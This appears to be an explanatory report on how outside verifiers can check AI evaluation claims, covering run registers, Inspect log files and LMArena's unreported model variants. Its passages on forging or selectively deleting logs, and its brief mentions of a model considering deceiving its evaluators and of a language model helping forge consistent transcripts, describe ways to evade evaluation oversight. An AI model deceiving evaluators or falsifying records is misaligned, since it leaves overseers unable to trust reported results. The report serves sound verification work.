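# Complete run logs and audit trails for verifying AI evaluations

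## What a verifier needs from an evaluation record

In an AI evaluation, someone gives an AI system a task and uses a grading rule to score what it does. Companies that build the most capable models run evaluations before a release, partly to find out whether a model could give serious help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Each evaluation leaves some record of settings, answers, scores, error messages and notes on runs that went wrong. Almost everyone who relies on the result sees only a percentage or a statement that the model stayed below some threshold, not the record itself. A *verifier* is a person or body outside the developer who checks such claims, and can check only what the developer recorded, kept and handed over.

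### How a test produces a number

The chain starts with one particular version of a model. Developers save many versions during training, and the one customers use may not be the one that was tested. Two providers may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Testers also choose settings, such as how much randomness to allow in the model's word choice and how long it may reason before answering.

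The *harness* is the software that gives the model its tasks, prompts and tools and collects its answers. In a simple test, it sends a question and receives a reply. An *agent* is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. To test an agent, the harness runs a loop in which the model outputs an action, the harness carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or cost.

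Each try at a task is called an attempt. Models' outputs vary between attempts, so testers usually run several. The *transcript* of an attempt is the step-by-step record of what the model received, wrote and did. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

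A *grader* turns the transcript or the outcome into a score. It may be a few lines of code, a second language model with written instructions, or a person. Graders also make mistakes. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes erratic model judges and brittle matching rules, and concludes that the log should include the grader's input, instructions and decision alongside the model's answer.

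Finally, a verifier needs the formula that combines many results into one score. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k is its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and pass^k is its chance of succeeding on all *k*, *p*^*k*. At a success rate of 75% and three attempts, pass@k is about 98% and pass^k is about 42%.

An *evaluation run* is one execution of a test on one model with fixed settings. A run counts even if it crashes, or if someone stops it halfway or never reports it. The *run log* is the file that holds a run's settings, transcripts, errors and scores.

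### What outsiders confirm

Developers do most of this testing themselves. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of frontier developers, describes a typical process in which internal teams first test for dangerous capabilities and then, if the model crosses a threshold, test the safeguards. Internal teams know the system best, and some of the work is hard to do anywhere else. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an example from the release of gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI retrained the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst case. It then invited outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work, because the infrastructure and expertise are rare outside major laboratories. It shared evaluation transcripts with the reviewers over several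 weeks and changed the procedure on their advice.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe companies that evaluate their own models as "checking their own homework", and report that most outside evaluators get no more access than an ordinary user.

The Frontier Model Forum defines a *confirmatory assessment* as one in which an outsider examines how the developer carried out its own tests and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In an independent assessment, outsiders use their own methods. Confirmation can involve replication testing (running key tests again), methodology review (asking whether the test measures what the developer claims) or holistic review (following the reasoning from results to the safety conclusion). The Forum lists the selective use of supportive data among the flaws that holistic reviewers look for. A reviewer can find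 that flaw only if they have the unsupportive data too, but the materials that the Forum lists for such a review (risk analyses, system documentation, testing evidence, decision criteria) do not include a list of every run.

### One score from 510 attempts

A hypothetical case shows why such a list matters. A developer tests a new model on 100 hacking tasks in a simulated network, with three attempts at each, so a full run yields 300 transcripts. The developer has committed in advance to adding safeguards if the score reaches 65%. A server failure ends the first run after 90 attempts. An engineer stops the second run after the first 40 tasks, when 84 of 120 attempts (70%) have succeeded. The engineer then changes one sentence of the prompt and starts a third run. This run finishes, and the developer publishes its score of 60%.

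The old sentence may have given away part of the solution, so the change fixed a flaw. Or the new sentence may omit something that any competent attacker would tell the model, in which case 60% understates the danger. The first 40 tasks may also be easier than the rest. To decide between these explanations, a verifier needs the old prompt and its results on the same 40 tasks, as well as the 300 transcripts of the third run.

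A verifier also needs to check the arithmetic. Suppose that in the third run the model solved 50 tasks on all three attempts, 10 on two, 10 on one and 30 on none. That makes 180 successes in 300 attempts, hence the 60%. But the model solved 70 of the 100 tasks at least once. For an intruder who can make three attempts, the relevant figure is 70%, which is above the developer's own threshold.

A verifier also needs a *run register*, which lists every run started, whatever its outcome. The other record needed is an *audit trail*, a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted what.

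| The verifier's question | Record that answers it | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| How many runs did the developer start? | Run register | Three |
| Why did two of them stop? | Run logs of the aborted runs; audit trail | A server failure; an engineer's decision |
| What changed before the third run? | Prompts and settings in both run logs | One sentence of the prompt |
| Who changed it, and after which results? | Audit trail, read beside the second run's scores | The engineer, at 70% on 40 tasks |
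| Which model took the test? | Model version, provider and settings in the run log | The version that the log names, which may not be the one on sale |
| Why did this attempt count as a success? | Its transcript, with the grader's input, rules and decision | Differs from attempt to attempt |
| How did 300 results become one score? | Scoring code, in the exact version used | Successes divided by attempts |
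| Has anyone altered the files since? | Audit trail, if staff cannot edit it | Unknown without one |

Much of this is already recommended practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs of both the model under test and any model that grades it, to note the model version, provider, code version and settings, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. It also asks them to record the settings they tried and discarded, and to adjust prompts on tasks that don't count toward the final score. The engineer in the example broke that last rule, and a verifier could see this only in the second run's log. But the guidance is written for outside evaluators, and developers hold most of these records. Its logging advice also doesn't cover protecting the files against later changes.

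### Completeness, integrity, traceability and access

A record can fail a verifier in four ways, and each needs a test of its own.

*Completeness* means that every run is in the record. It is the hardest requirement to establish from the record itself, because a missing run leaves no gap in a folder of files. The verifier needs something to compare the files with, such as a register that the harness fills in automatically whenever a run starts, or an account of computing time. Brundage and colleagues' list of materials for a moderately demanding audit includes records of how a company allocates its computing power.

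*Integrity* means that nobody has altered or deleted anything in the record without leaving a trace. It covers only changes made after the record was written, so a record with integrity may still have been wrong from the start.

*Traceability* means that a reader can follow the published number back to the exact model, harness, grader and transcripts that produced it.

*Access* means that the verifier can open and read the record, under terms the developer has agreed to. If the developer selects the material first, the verifier sees *curated evidence*. If the developer only states in writing that no other runs took place, that statement is an *attestation*, which the verifier may be unable to check.

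A record can have any one of these properties without the others. The developer in the example might keep all three runs in a folder that any employee can edit, with no note of which code produced the score and no access for outsiders. That record is complete but has none of the other properties. If the developer instead locked the third run's transcripts against any change, but discarded the other two runs, did not record the model version and showed the file to nobody, the record would have only integrity. The developer could also trace the 60% back through the scoring code to all 300 transcripts, but keep them in editable files closed to outsiders and delete the aborted runs. Finally, it might give a verifier everything it still has, when that is only a few dozen transcripts in plain text files, with no model version or list of runs. The verifier may well come away with a good impression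 of the developer, but would be no more certain of the 60%.

Audits differ in how many of these properties the auditors take on trust. In Brundage and colleagues' scheme, auditors at the lowest of four levels accept company statements largely at face value. At the second level, they see samples of the testing logs and reproduce a sample of the internal tests, assuming that the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving them. Logs built to reveal tampering across the whole infrastructure appear only at the fourth level, which Brundage and colleagues judged not yet feasible in January 2026.

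### Why not run the test again?

A sceptic can argue that most of this is unnecessary, and that a verifier who doubts the 60% should get the model and run the 100 tasks again. The new result would not depend on anyone's record-keeping or honesty. If the developer had invented all 300 transcripts, rerunning the tasks would probably expose the fraud, while careful reading might not.

For some purposes, repeating an evaluation works better than reading its logs. The Frontier Model Forum reports that replication often reveals errors in how the original team implemented a test, surprising sensitivity to small changes in wording, and unrecognised bias in the scoring. Someone who reads only the original logs can miss all of these, because the logs come from the same faulty set-up.

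Repeating an evaluation can show whether a number is reproducible, but not which other numbers the developer obtained. Rerunning the example with the final prompt would give a score close to the published 60%, but would not reveal the 70% obtained under the earlier prompt. Selection by luck is a little easier to catch, since an unusually low score should not recur. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues count cherry-picking among the things that their second level can detect. In this example, however, chance would move the score by only about 1.5 percentage points from one full run to the next (one standard deviation), judging from the 20 tasks on which the three attempts disagreed. If the developer made five such runs and published the lowest score, it would be on average about 1.7 points below the model's true rate. A single repeat, which also has 1.5 points of noise, could not reliably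 detect that difference.

Repeating an evaluation also does not recover what the model did the first time. The new transcripts will serve just as well for studying common behaviour, but they may not capture rare behaviour. If a model does something alarming once in 300 attempts on average, a repeat of 300 attempts has a 37% chance of missing it. The behaviour may not show in the score either, because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a model that considers deceiving its evaluators and then answers honestly gets the same score as one that never considered it.

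Rerunning an evaluation can also reproduce its mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline part of τ-Bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks, including ambiguous instructions, database errors and reference answers that contradicted the airline's policy. Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the search for faults began with tasks that almost every agent failed. Still, anyone who reran the original 50 tasks and looked only at the scores would have confirmed the lower figure. The researchers believe that reading a few logs closely yields more than additional runs do, but this is a judgement about value for money and will not hold for every test.

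Full replication is also expensive, the Frontier Model Forum notes, and may require a near-identical model version and techniques that the developer will not share. Outputs can vary even with the randomness setting at zero, for reasons such as how a provider batches requests, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. A faithful replication also needs the exact prompts and scoring rules of the original, so a verifier needs a traceable record before starting.

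The register is therefore useful to verifiers with limited money, even if they trust repeated runs more than documents. The Forum says that assessors usually repeat only the results that raise concern, such as those close to a threshold. In the example, the published 60% would qualify, but the repeat most worth paying for is the first 40 tasks under both prompts. Nobody outside the company would think to ask for that without knowing about the second run.

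## What an Inspect log file records and what it leaves out

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It supplies a harness, ready-made graders and a log format, and it automatically writes a log for every test. If the developer in the hypothetical case had used Inspect, the log of the third run would contain most of what a verifier needs to check the 60%, but it would not show that the other two runs took place.

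In Inspect's terminology, a test made up of 100 hacking problems is one "task", each problem is a "sample", each pass through all the problems is an "epoch", and the grader is a "scorer".

### Two file formats

Inspect saves logs as compressed .eval files by default, but it can also save them as plain-text .json files. A .eval file is typically about one eighth the size of the same log in .json, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*, and a program can open one attempt in it without loading the rest. Both features help because logs can run to several gigabytes.

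Logs of agent runs are long because the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step. If an attempt takes 100 steps and each adds one message, a log that kept every request in full would hold 5,050 messages (1 + 2 + … + 100). Newer versions of Inspect store each message once and point back to it. UK AISI reports that this, together with better compression, makes logs of typical agent tests about ten times smaller.

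The file format makes little difference to a verifier. One command prints either kind of file as plain text, and another prints the schema, a formal description of the fields, which a verifier can use to write their own software to read the log.

### The header

The header at the top of the file describes the run as a whole. According to UK AISI's field-by-field reference, *inspect_ai.log*, it includes the test's name, version and source file, the dataset and the IDs of its tasks, the agent program with its arguments, the graders, and the limits on time, messages, cost and tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The header also shows whether the tester restricted the run to certain tasks. If someone uses Inspect's control commands to change a setting during the run, the log records the change, who made it and when.

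The header records package versions and the Git commit, which identifies one saved state of a code repository. A flag called "dirty" marks runs that started from a folder with uncommitted changes. If the engineer in the example edited the prompt and started the third run without committing the edit, a verifier could see from the flag that the commit does not fully describe the code. The header has no field for the edit itself, so the verifier would have to find the changed sentence by comparing the prompts in the two runs' transcripts.

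The log records the model's name, such as "openai/gpt-6-luna", and its settings. The name does not identify the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), so the log cannot show whether the tested version is the one on sale. Since version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, Inspect has also stored the provider's own ID numbers for requests and responses, according to UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026). The provider can use these to look up a particular request, which is useful when one organisation tests another's model. But when a developer tests its own model, the provider is the party whose claims need checking.

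### The attempts

Below the header, each attempt has its own entry. It contains the task's input and reference answer, any setup script, start and finish times, token use, errors, the conversation, the scores, and a list of *events*. The events include calls to the model, tool calls with their arguments, and commands run in the sandbox (the isolated computer where an agent works). The events usually show what the model saw at a given moment more accurately than the conversation does, because some agents replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary.

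A score consists of a value and, if the grader supplies them, the extracted answer, an explanation and further details. If the grader is a language model, those details can include the full grading exchange, which Kirgis and colleagues ask logs to contain. But a custom grader can return just "C" for correct or "I" for incorrect. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* advises testers to include the extracted answer as well, since otherwise nobody can see what the grader compared.

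According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, when a grading model produces no readable verdict, Inspect's built-in model graders mark the attempt as unscored, with a reason, and the attempt drops out of the average. This can change the result. The model never solved 30 of the tasks. If the grader failed on every attempt at six of them, the score would rise from 60% to 64%, just under the developer's threshold of 65%. The header counts scored and unscored attempts separately, so a verifier can spot the problem before opening any transcripts.

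By default, Inspect keeps the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that produced an error. For the other calls, a verifier relies on Inspect's own record of what passed between harness and model, which has had bugs. Until version 0.3.284, released on 25 October 2026, the inputs and outputs in the log could change if an agent later edited a message. A fix three days later stopped agents' commands from bypassing the recording of the transcript. Neither bug involved dishonesty, and neither would be visible in the file. A verifier can, however, use the version number in the header to check which known bugs might affect the log.

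The log may also lack the model's reasoning before it answers. Amazon's Bedrock service returns the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in encrypted form. When an evaluation reaches Claude 4.7 or a later Claude model through LiteLLM, an intermediary program, the log contains summaries of that model's reasoning.

A tester can also set an option that makes Inspect leave the attempts out of the log and keep only the header with its totals. The header shows that the tester chose this, but nobody can trace the score beyond those totals.

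### From 60% to a single transcript

Suppose the developer hands over the complete log of the third run. The results field shows an accuracy of 0.60, the name of the grader, and that Inspect took the mean of the three attempts at each task. It also shows that 300 attempts were planned and 300 completed. Another field holds the combined score for each task (1, 0.67, 0.33 or 0), and the mean of these scores is 0.60. The verifier can also use them to count the tasks that the model solved at least once, and so calculate the 70% without asking the developer for anything more.

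In task 17, which has a score of 0.67, the model had to break into a server and report a secret string stored there. The entry for the second attempt gives the score as "C", and the extracted answer matches the reference answer. The verifier goes through the events and finds that the model got the string from a backup file that the test's setup script had left open to every user. The grader applied its rule correctly, but the attempt is poor evidence of hacking skill. If the same file is open in 20 other tasks, the developer's test is flawed.

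A verifier can recalculate the result without running the tested model again. The simplest check is to average the 300 recorded scores again, which catches arithmetic errors but not wrong grades. To check the grades, the verifier can run `inspect score`, which applies the original grader or a different one to the saved outputs. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* notes that this skips the generation phase and so saves most of the time and cost.

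Regrading may not reproduce the original verdict if the grader is a language model. If the grader checked the state of the sandbox, such as whether a file had changed, regrading can't repeat that check because Inspect deletes sandboxes by default once a test is over.

Regrading also requires the right version of the grader. In version 0.3.270, released on 25 September 2026, UK AISI corrected a grader called f1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. The grader now counts repeated words, which can raise or lower scores. A verifier who regraded an August log with October software might get a different score from the developer's even if neither had done anything wrong.

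Regrading a log, or resuming the run it describes, is a security risk because either can run code and use settings that the log names, and whoever wrote the log controls every field in it. UK AISI therefore tells users to do either only with logs they trust. A verifier can't reasonably assume that a log is trustworthy, so it is safer to regrade on an isolated computer with a grader from the verifier's own copy of the code. Reading a log or recomputing its averages does not by default run any file that the log names.

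A verifier who wants to run the model again can use `inspect log export-config` to turn the log into a settings file for the new run. The log doesn't contain the test's code or data, so the verifier still needs those from the developer.

### Failed and retried runs

If a run hits an error or the tester interrupts it, Inspect still writes a log containing the attempts completed by then, with a status of "error" or "cancelled". If the whole program crashes, for example because the computer runs out of memory, the status stays at "started". Attempts not yet written to the file remain in a temporary database for three days, according to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, and a recovery command can add them to the log.

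A tester can finish a failed run with the command `inspect eval-retry`, which reuses the completed attempts and writes a new log, leaving the failed one in place. The command for batches of tests, `inspect eval-set`, retries failed tests automatically, up to ten times. Once a test succeeds, the command deletes the logs of its failed runs. UK AISI's *Eval Sets* presents this clean-up as a feature, and UK AISI's *inspect ai* lists it as on by default. Testers who want to keep the failed logs have to add the option `--no-retry-cleanup`.

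The documentation is inconsistent about which logs the clean-up removes. *Handling Errors* still describes logs with the status "started" as exempt. But according to the changelog, since 6 October 2026 the clean-up has also removed older interrupted logs left by the batch's own attempts, along with their temporary databases. The changelog is probably right, since its entry is dated and specific.

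Most of the deleted files probably matter little, because they record network faults and rate limits, and the new log keeps their completed attempts. But in the hypothetical case, a batch command would have retried the run that the server failure ended, and the final log would have looked like one clean run. The deleted file may also have held the only full transcripts of attempts that crashed. A log has only one field for the code revision, so if someone edited the test between tries, it may attribute reused attempts to the wrong code. A verifier would discover that from the failed log. Until version 0.3.264, released on 16 September 2026, an interrupted retry could also cause Inspect to rerun or lose attempts that an earlier try had completed.

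Some evaluation services keep less of a run's history. Mistral AI's *Retry failed records* describes a service that reruns only the failed items and patches the new results into the original run, with "No duplicate runs, no manual cleanup". In its example, the tester supplies corrected task code, so a single run can combine results from two versions of the code. This is convenient for debugging a test, but a verifier would prefer to have the duplicate runs.

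Inspect can also retry a single attempt within a run, if the tester allows it. The log then keeps the error message and the events from the last model call onward, but not the whole abandoned attempt. UK AISI warns that such retries can distort the score if errors are more common on certain inputs, because those inputs get extra chances to succeed. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of attempts, fails in 30% and crashes in 20%. If crashes count as failures, the score is 50%. If the tester excludes crashes, or retries until nothing crashes, the score is 62.5%. Each policy has defenders, and the log's header shows which one the tester chose.

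A log can have the status "success" even if a crash interrupted some of the attempts. After a crash, a tester can tell Inspect to treat the attempts that were in progress as errors, and the recovered log gets the status "success" once every planned attempt has some final state. A tester can also stop a run early and let current attempts finish, which also produces an ordinary log. The counts of planned, completed and logged attempts are therefore more informative than the status.

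### Editing a finished log

Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to change a log after a run, such as a bug in the grader. Inspect's functions and commands for doing this leave very different records of the change. UK AISI's *inspect log* covers several of the commands in the table.

| Operation | Effect | Trace in the file |
|---|---|---|
| `edit_score()` | Changes or adds a score | Earlier scores, with the author, time and reason of each edit; an event in the transcript |
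| `recompute_metrics()` | Recalculates the averages | No field for the old averages |
| `edit_eval_log()` | Changes labels and notes on the run | Original values and a history of changes |
| `invalidate_samples()` | Marks attempts as invalid | Time and, if given, author and reason; a companion function removes the mark without asking for either |
| `inspect log exclude` | Takes attempts out of the averages | Earlier scores, with author and reason |
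| `inspect log zero` | Gives attempts the score of an agent that did nothing | Earlier scores, with author and reason |
| `inspect score --action overwrite` | Replaces old scores with new ones | Old scores disappear from the new version; by default the original file survives beside it |
| `inspect log recover --overwrite` | Replaces a crashed log with a recovered one | The crashed version disappears |
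| `write_eval_log()` | Saves a log from the computer's memory to a file | None of its own |

The last row undermines the others. UK AISI describes the score history as a complete audit trail, which is accurate for changes made with `edit_score()`. But *Log Files* also shows users how to load a log, edit it as they like and save it with `write_eval_log()`. The developer could take the third run's log, relabel 30 successes as failures, recompute the average and publish 50%. The file would be valid and its score history would show no edits. Even when an edit is recorded, the author's name is only text that the editor supplies.

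Regrading would expose a crude forgery of this kind, because the transcripts would still show 30 successes. To avoid this, the forger would also have to rewrite the transcripts and keep the messages, events, token counts and times consistent with one another. This would be laborious, but nothing in the format prevents it, and a language model could do much of the work.

### What an ordinary file cannot prove

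Traceability is Inspect's strongest point. With default settings, a verifier can trace a percentage back to a single command within a single attempt, and can also find the prompt, the grader and usually the code version. It is harder to establish which model was run and what uncommitted code was used.

The Inspect log format has no way to reveal whether someone has changed a file's contents. When Inspect saves to Amazon's S3 storage service, it can refuse to overwrite a file that another process has changed in the meantime. This helps prevent colleagues from accidentally overwriting each other's changes, but it doesn't stop a developer from deliberately altering a log. UK AISI notes that the contents of Hugging Face's buckets, another storage option, can be changed. Developers who want to prove that a log is unaltered need to use tamper-evident storage or give someone else a copy as soon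 as the run ends.

A verifier can fairly easily notice attempts missing from a run, because the log's header gives the planned number of attempts and the IDs of the tasks. A missing run is harder to notice, because the standard file name consists of a time, the test's name and a unique ID, with no serial number that would reveal a deletion. Inspect can produce an index of a folder of logs, but the index covers only the files in the folder at that moment. If the developer moved one run's log elsewhere before making the index, the index would still look complete.

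A developer could build a run register on top of Inspect using hooks, which are pieces of outside code that Inspect calls at set points in an evaluation. A hook could report each new run to a server that the testers don't control. This would catch runs that staff forgot to report more reliably than runs they wanted to hide, because they could disable the hook or use a different harness. Hooks can also fail by accident. Before version 0.3.262, released on 2 September 2026, hooks from extension packages sometimes silently failed to load.

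Giving others access to the logs is technically easy, but the developer decides whether to do it. Inspect's viewer shows the results, and readers can click any attempt to see its messages and the details of its score. Another command packs a folder of logs and the viewer into a small website, which anyone with the address can read in a browser. The developer chooses which logs go into that folder, so even a well-presented website may show only a selection.

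### Sharing the format

A verifier who examines several developers has much less work if they all use the same log format. Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and others, and records the results in the same fields for all of them. The same script can therefore list runs with uncommitted code, or attempts that ended in an error, for any of these models. Inspect Scout, a tool for searching transcripts, also reads the log files directly.

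*Package system files*, a note that accompanies vitals, an evaluation package for R, describes a bug that the developers had to patch in their bundled copy of the Inspect viewer. If a user requested one .json log while another was still loading, the viewer could return the contents of the wrong log and swap the details of the two in its list. The bug did not affect .eval files, but it is a good reason to confirm important findings in the log file itself rather than in the viewer.

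Transluce, a research organisation, takes a different approach to a common schema with AgentRun, the format used by Docent, its tool for analysing agents' transcripts. Transluce's *Inspect* describes functions that convert a single .eval file or upload a directory of them. Inspect's log format is tied to the program that runs the test and can capture settings as they take effect. An analysis format can combine records from different sources, but it can only contain what the original software saved.

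Conversion can also lose information, even between Inspect's own two formats. Until version 0.3.278, of 9 October 2026, one mode of Inspect's conversion command dropped the error messages from the logs of failed evaluations. Until 28 October, the same mode also dropped the combined score for each task when it read .json logs. A verifier who receives converted records should ask for the original files too.

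## Unreported model variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. In 2025 a group of researchers reported that companies had tested dozens of unreleased models there and made few of the scores public. The published scores came from genuine votes, but readers had no list of all the tests that had been run.

### From votes to a score

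A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and receives two answers, from "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then presses one of four buttons (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site reveals the models' names only afterwards (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). Each comparison is called a "battle".

The site ranks models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from paired contests, because a simple share of battles won would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. This method gives each model *i* a strength β*ᵢ* and takes the chance that *i* beats *j* to be 1/(1 + e^(β*ⱼ* − β*ᵢ*)). The software finds the strengths that best fit the recorded votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. On the usual version of this scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of battles, and a lead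 of 17 points about 52%.

Each score has an uncertainty interval. A model's official rank is one plus the number of models that score higher by more than this uncertainty, so a small difference in score may not change the rank.

### Twenty-seven code names

The operator, then called LMArena, also let developers test unreleased models under code names. Once a model had enough votes, LMArena sent the result to its developer and took the model off the site. A developer could enter several variants at once and later publish only one. The data LMArena released did not include the other variants' battles.

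Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to count these variants from outside LMArena. Most of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they had learned of the practice after asking LMArena why one of those models appeared in so few battles. Between January and March 2025, they used a program to collect 5,864 battles and ask the models "Who are you?" Many answered with something like "Llama, trained by Meta." If a code-named model consistently named one company, the researchers attributed it to that company. LMArena discards votes from conversations in which a model reveals its identity, and the program voted only for ties, so the count should not have affected the rankings.

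The researchers attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, for a total of 43. Another 14 code names remained unidentified.

The figure of 27 is fairly well supported. The paper's appendix lists all 27 code names and how many replies from each identified the model as Meta's. There were at least eight such replies for each of 20 code names, and between one and four for each of the other seven, "unicorn-engine-1" to "unicorn-engine-7". These replies can be wrong. For example, some models whose replies named OpenAI or Google as the developer belonged to a research project run by LMArena. Two code names can also stand for the same model. So 27 is a good estimate of how many code names Meta used, and perhaps a little more than the number of different models it tested.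 In its published reply, LMArena disputes several of the paper's numbers but not this one.

According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second. The abstract doesn't name the company. The listed model was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In April 2025, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that Meta had released for download. Leaderboard readers had therefore lacked both the other variants' scores and a clear statement of what the listed model was.

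### How much the best of several runs exaggerates

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 5 percentage points. If the developer runs the test ten times, the best score will average about 7.7 points above 50% and the worst about 7.7 points below.

| Independent runs | Average best score | Average worst score |
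|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 44.2% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 42.3% |
| 27 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| 50 | 61.2% | 38.8% |

A developer who published only the best of 27 runs would report about 60%, and the log of that run would pass every check. The effect is smaller if there are tasks the model always solves or never solves, since those add no noise. In the hypothetical hacking test, where the standard deviation was 1.5 points, the best of 27 runs would score about 3 points above the average run.

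Singh and colleagues prove that reporting only the best of several scores exaggerates performance on average, unless the scores never vary. Let *F*(*x*) be the probability that one score is at most *x*. The best of *N* independent scores is at most *x* only if all of them are, which has probability *F*(*x*)^*N*. For two or more scores, this is smaller than *F*(*x*) wherever *F*(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1. The average best score therefore exceeds the average score by the area between the two curves, ∫(*F* − *F*^*N*) d*x*. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the average lowest score is below the average score.

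But the proof doesn't show how much of the winner's advantage is luck and how much is quality. If all the variants are equally good, the whole advantage is luck and should disappear in a new test. If they differ in quality, part of the advantage is real, so the winner's score overstates its ability by less than its lead over the average variant.

The researchers tried this on the real leaderboard in March 2025. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, one of Cohere's models, without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

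If the reported margins are the usual 95% intervals, the gap between two identical copies would have a standard deviation of about 15 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 17. The 38-point gap between the larger models is a little over two standard deviations and probably reflects some real difference. These two pairs show that the choice of variant can move a model past its competitors, but they are little help in estimating how much Meta gained from its 27 variants.

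For larger numbers of variants, the paper relies on simulation, and its figures are hard to reconcile. The main text gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary box gives about 100 points from ten. Either gain is possible if the variants differ enough, so the result depends heavily on how much variation the researchers assumed.

### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the original version of the simulation drew scores from bell curves with an arbitrarily chosen spread, so the size of the gain came from that assumption and had nothing to do with the leaderboard. LMArena estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that the scores of the two identical copies had overlapping intervals, as expected.

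LMArena also defends the practice itself, saying that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had always published results only for models the public could use. It says that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models. It adds that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. It also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model, and that users benefit when they do.

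The estimate of 11 points is plausible if luck is the only source of the gain. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the highest score among 50 equally good variants would be about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes, it would be about 25 points too high. Both are well short of 100 points, but even 11 points can matter near the top of a leaderboard.

New votes correct a score inflated by luck, but slowly if the old votes still count. LMArena had been listing such models once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing and including those the developer had used to choose the variant. If a model has 3,000 votes from private testing and then collects 2,000 more, the combined score still contains three fifths of the original exaggeration, or nearly 7 of the 11 points.

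The evidence on fairness is mixed. The rules were public, but LMArena promised in its reply to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories, which may mean that the laboratories didn't know of the option or had no unreleased models to test.

LMArena's argument about finding the best model is the one that new votes cannot settle, because visitors may really prefer a variant chosen for its votes even if it is no better at other work. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training a small model largely on Arena data raised its win rate against a rival from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell slightly. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as judge instead of human votes, so the experiment is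 only indirect evidence about the leaderboard.

### The rules since 2025

LMArena changed several rules in the months after the paper. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, since superseded, allowed every developer to test multiple variants. In it, LMArena promised to publish a list of retired models from 15 June 2025 and all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. Anyone could use those votes to recompute the scores, but not to see which variants developers had tested and kept off the leaderboard. Under the policy, LMArena "may" release data on those variants, but it didn't have to.

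The reply had also included a promise to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule that LMArena (2025) adopted in September applies to any model first tested anonymously, regardless of the number of variants. Under this rule, the score is "preliminary" until "enough" new votes arrive, but no number is given. The label appeared on 18 September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The site can also discard early votes. The changelog shows that on 12 July 2026 it recalculated claude-fable-5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since 1 July, without giving a reason.

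Arena's policy of 30 April 2026 closes two other gaps (Arena, 2026). Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and the site will publish the score. A developer that wants a score listed shortly before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version.

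A developer may still enter several variants of an unreleased model, receive the results privately and withdraw any variant. Singh and colleagues had asked for permanent publication of every score, a public limit on variants (for example, three at a time) and disclosure of how many a developer had tested. The 2026 policy includes none of these measures. In it, Arena also says that it shares portions of its data, whereas in the mid-2025 policy it promised to share all the votes behind the leaderboard.

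### When the lowest score is the useful one

A company that wants to lead a leaderboard has a reason to report its highest score. In a test for dangerous capabilities, a company may instead be tempted to report its lowest score, because that could spare it extra safeguards or a delayed release.

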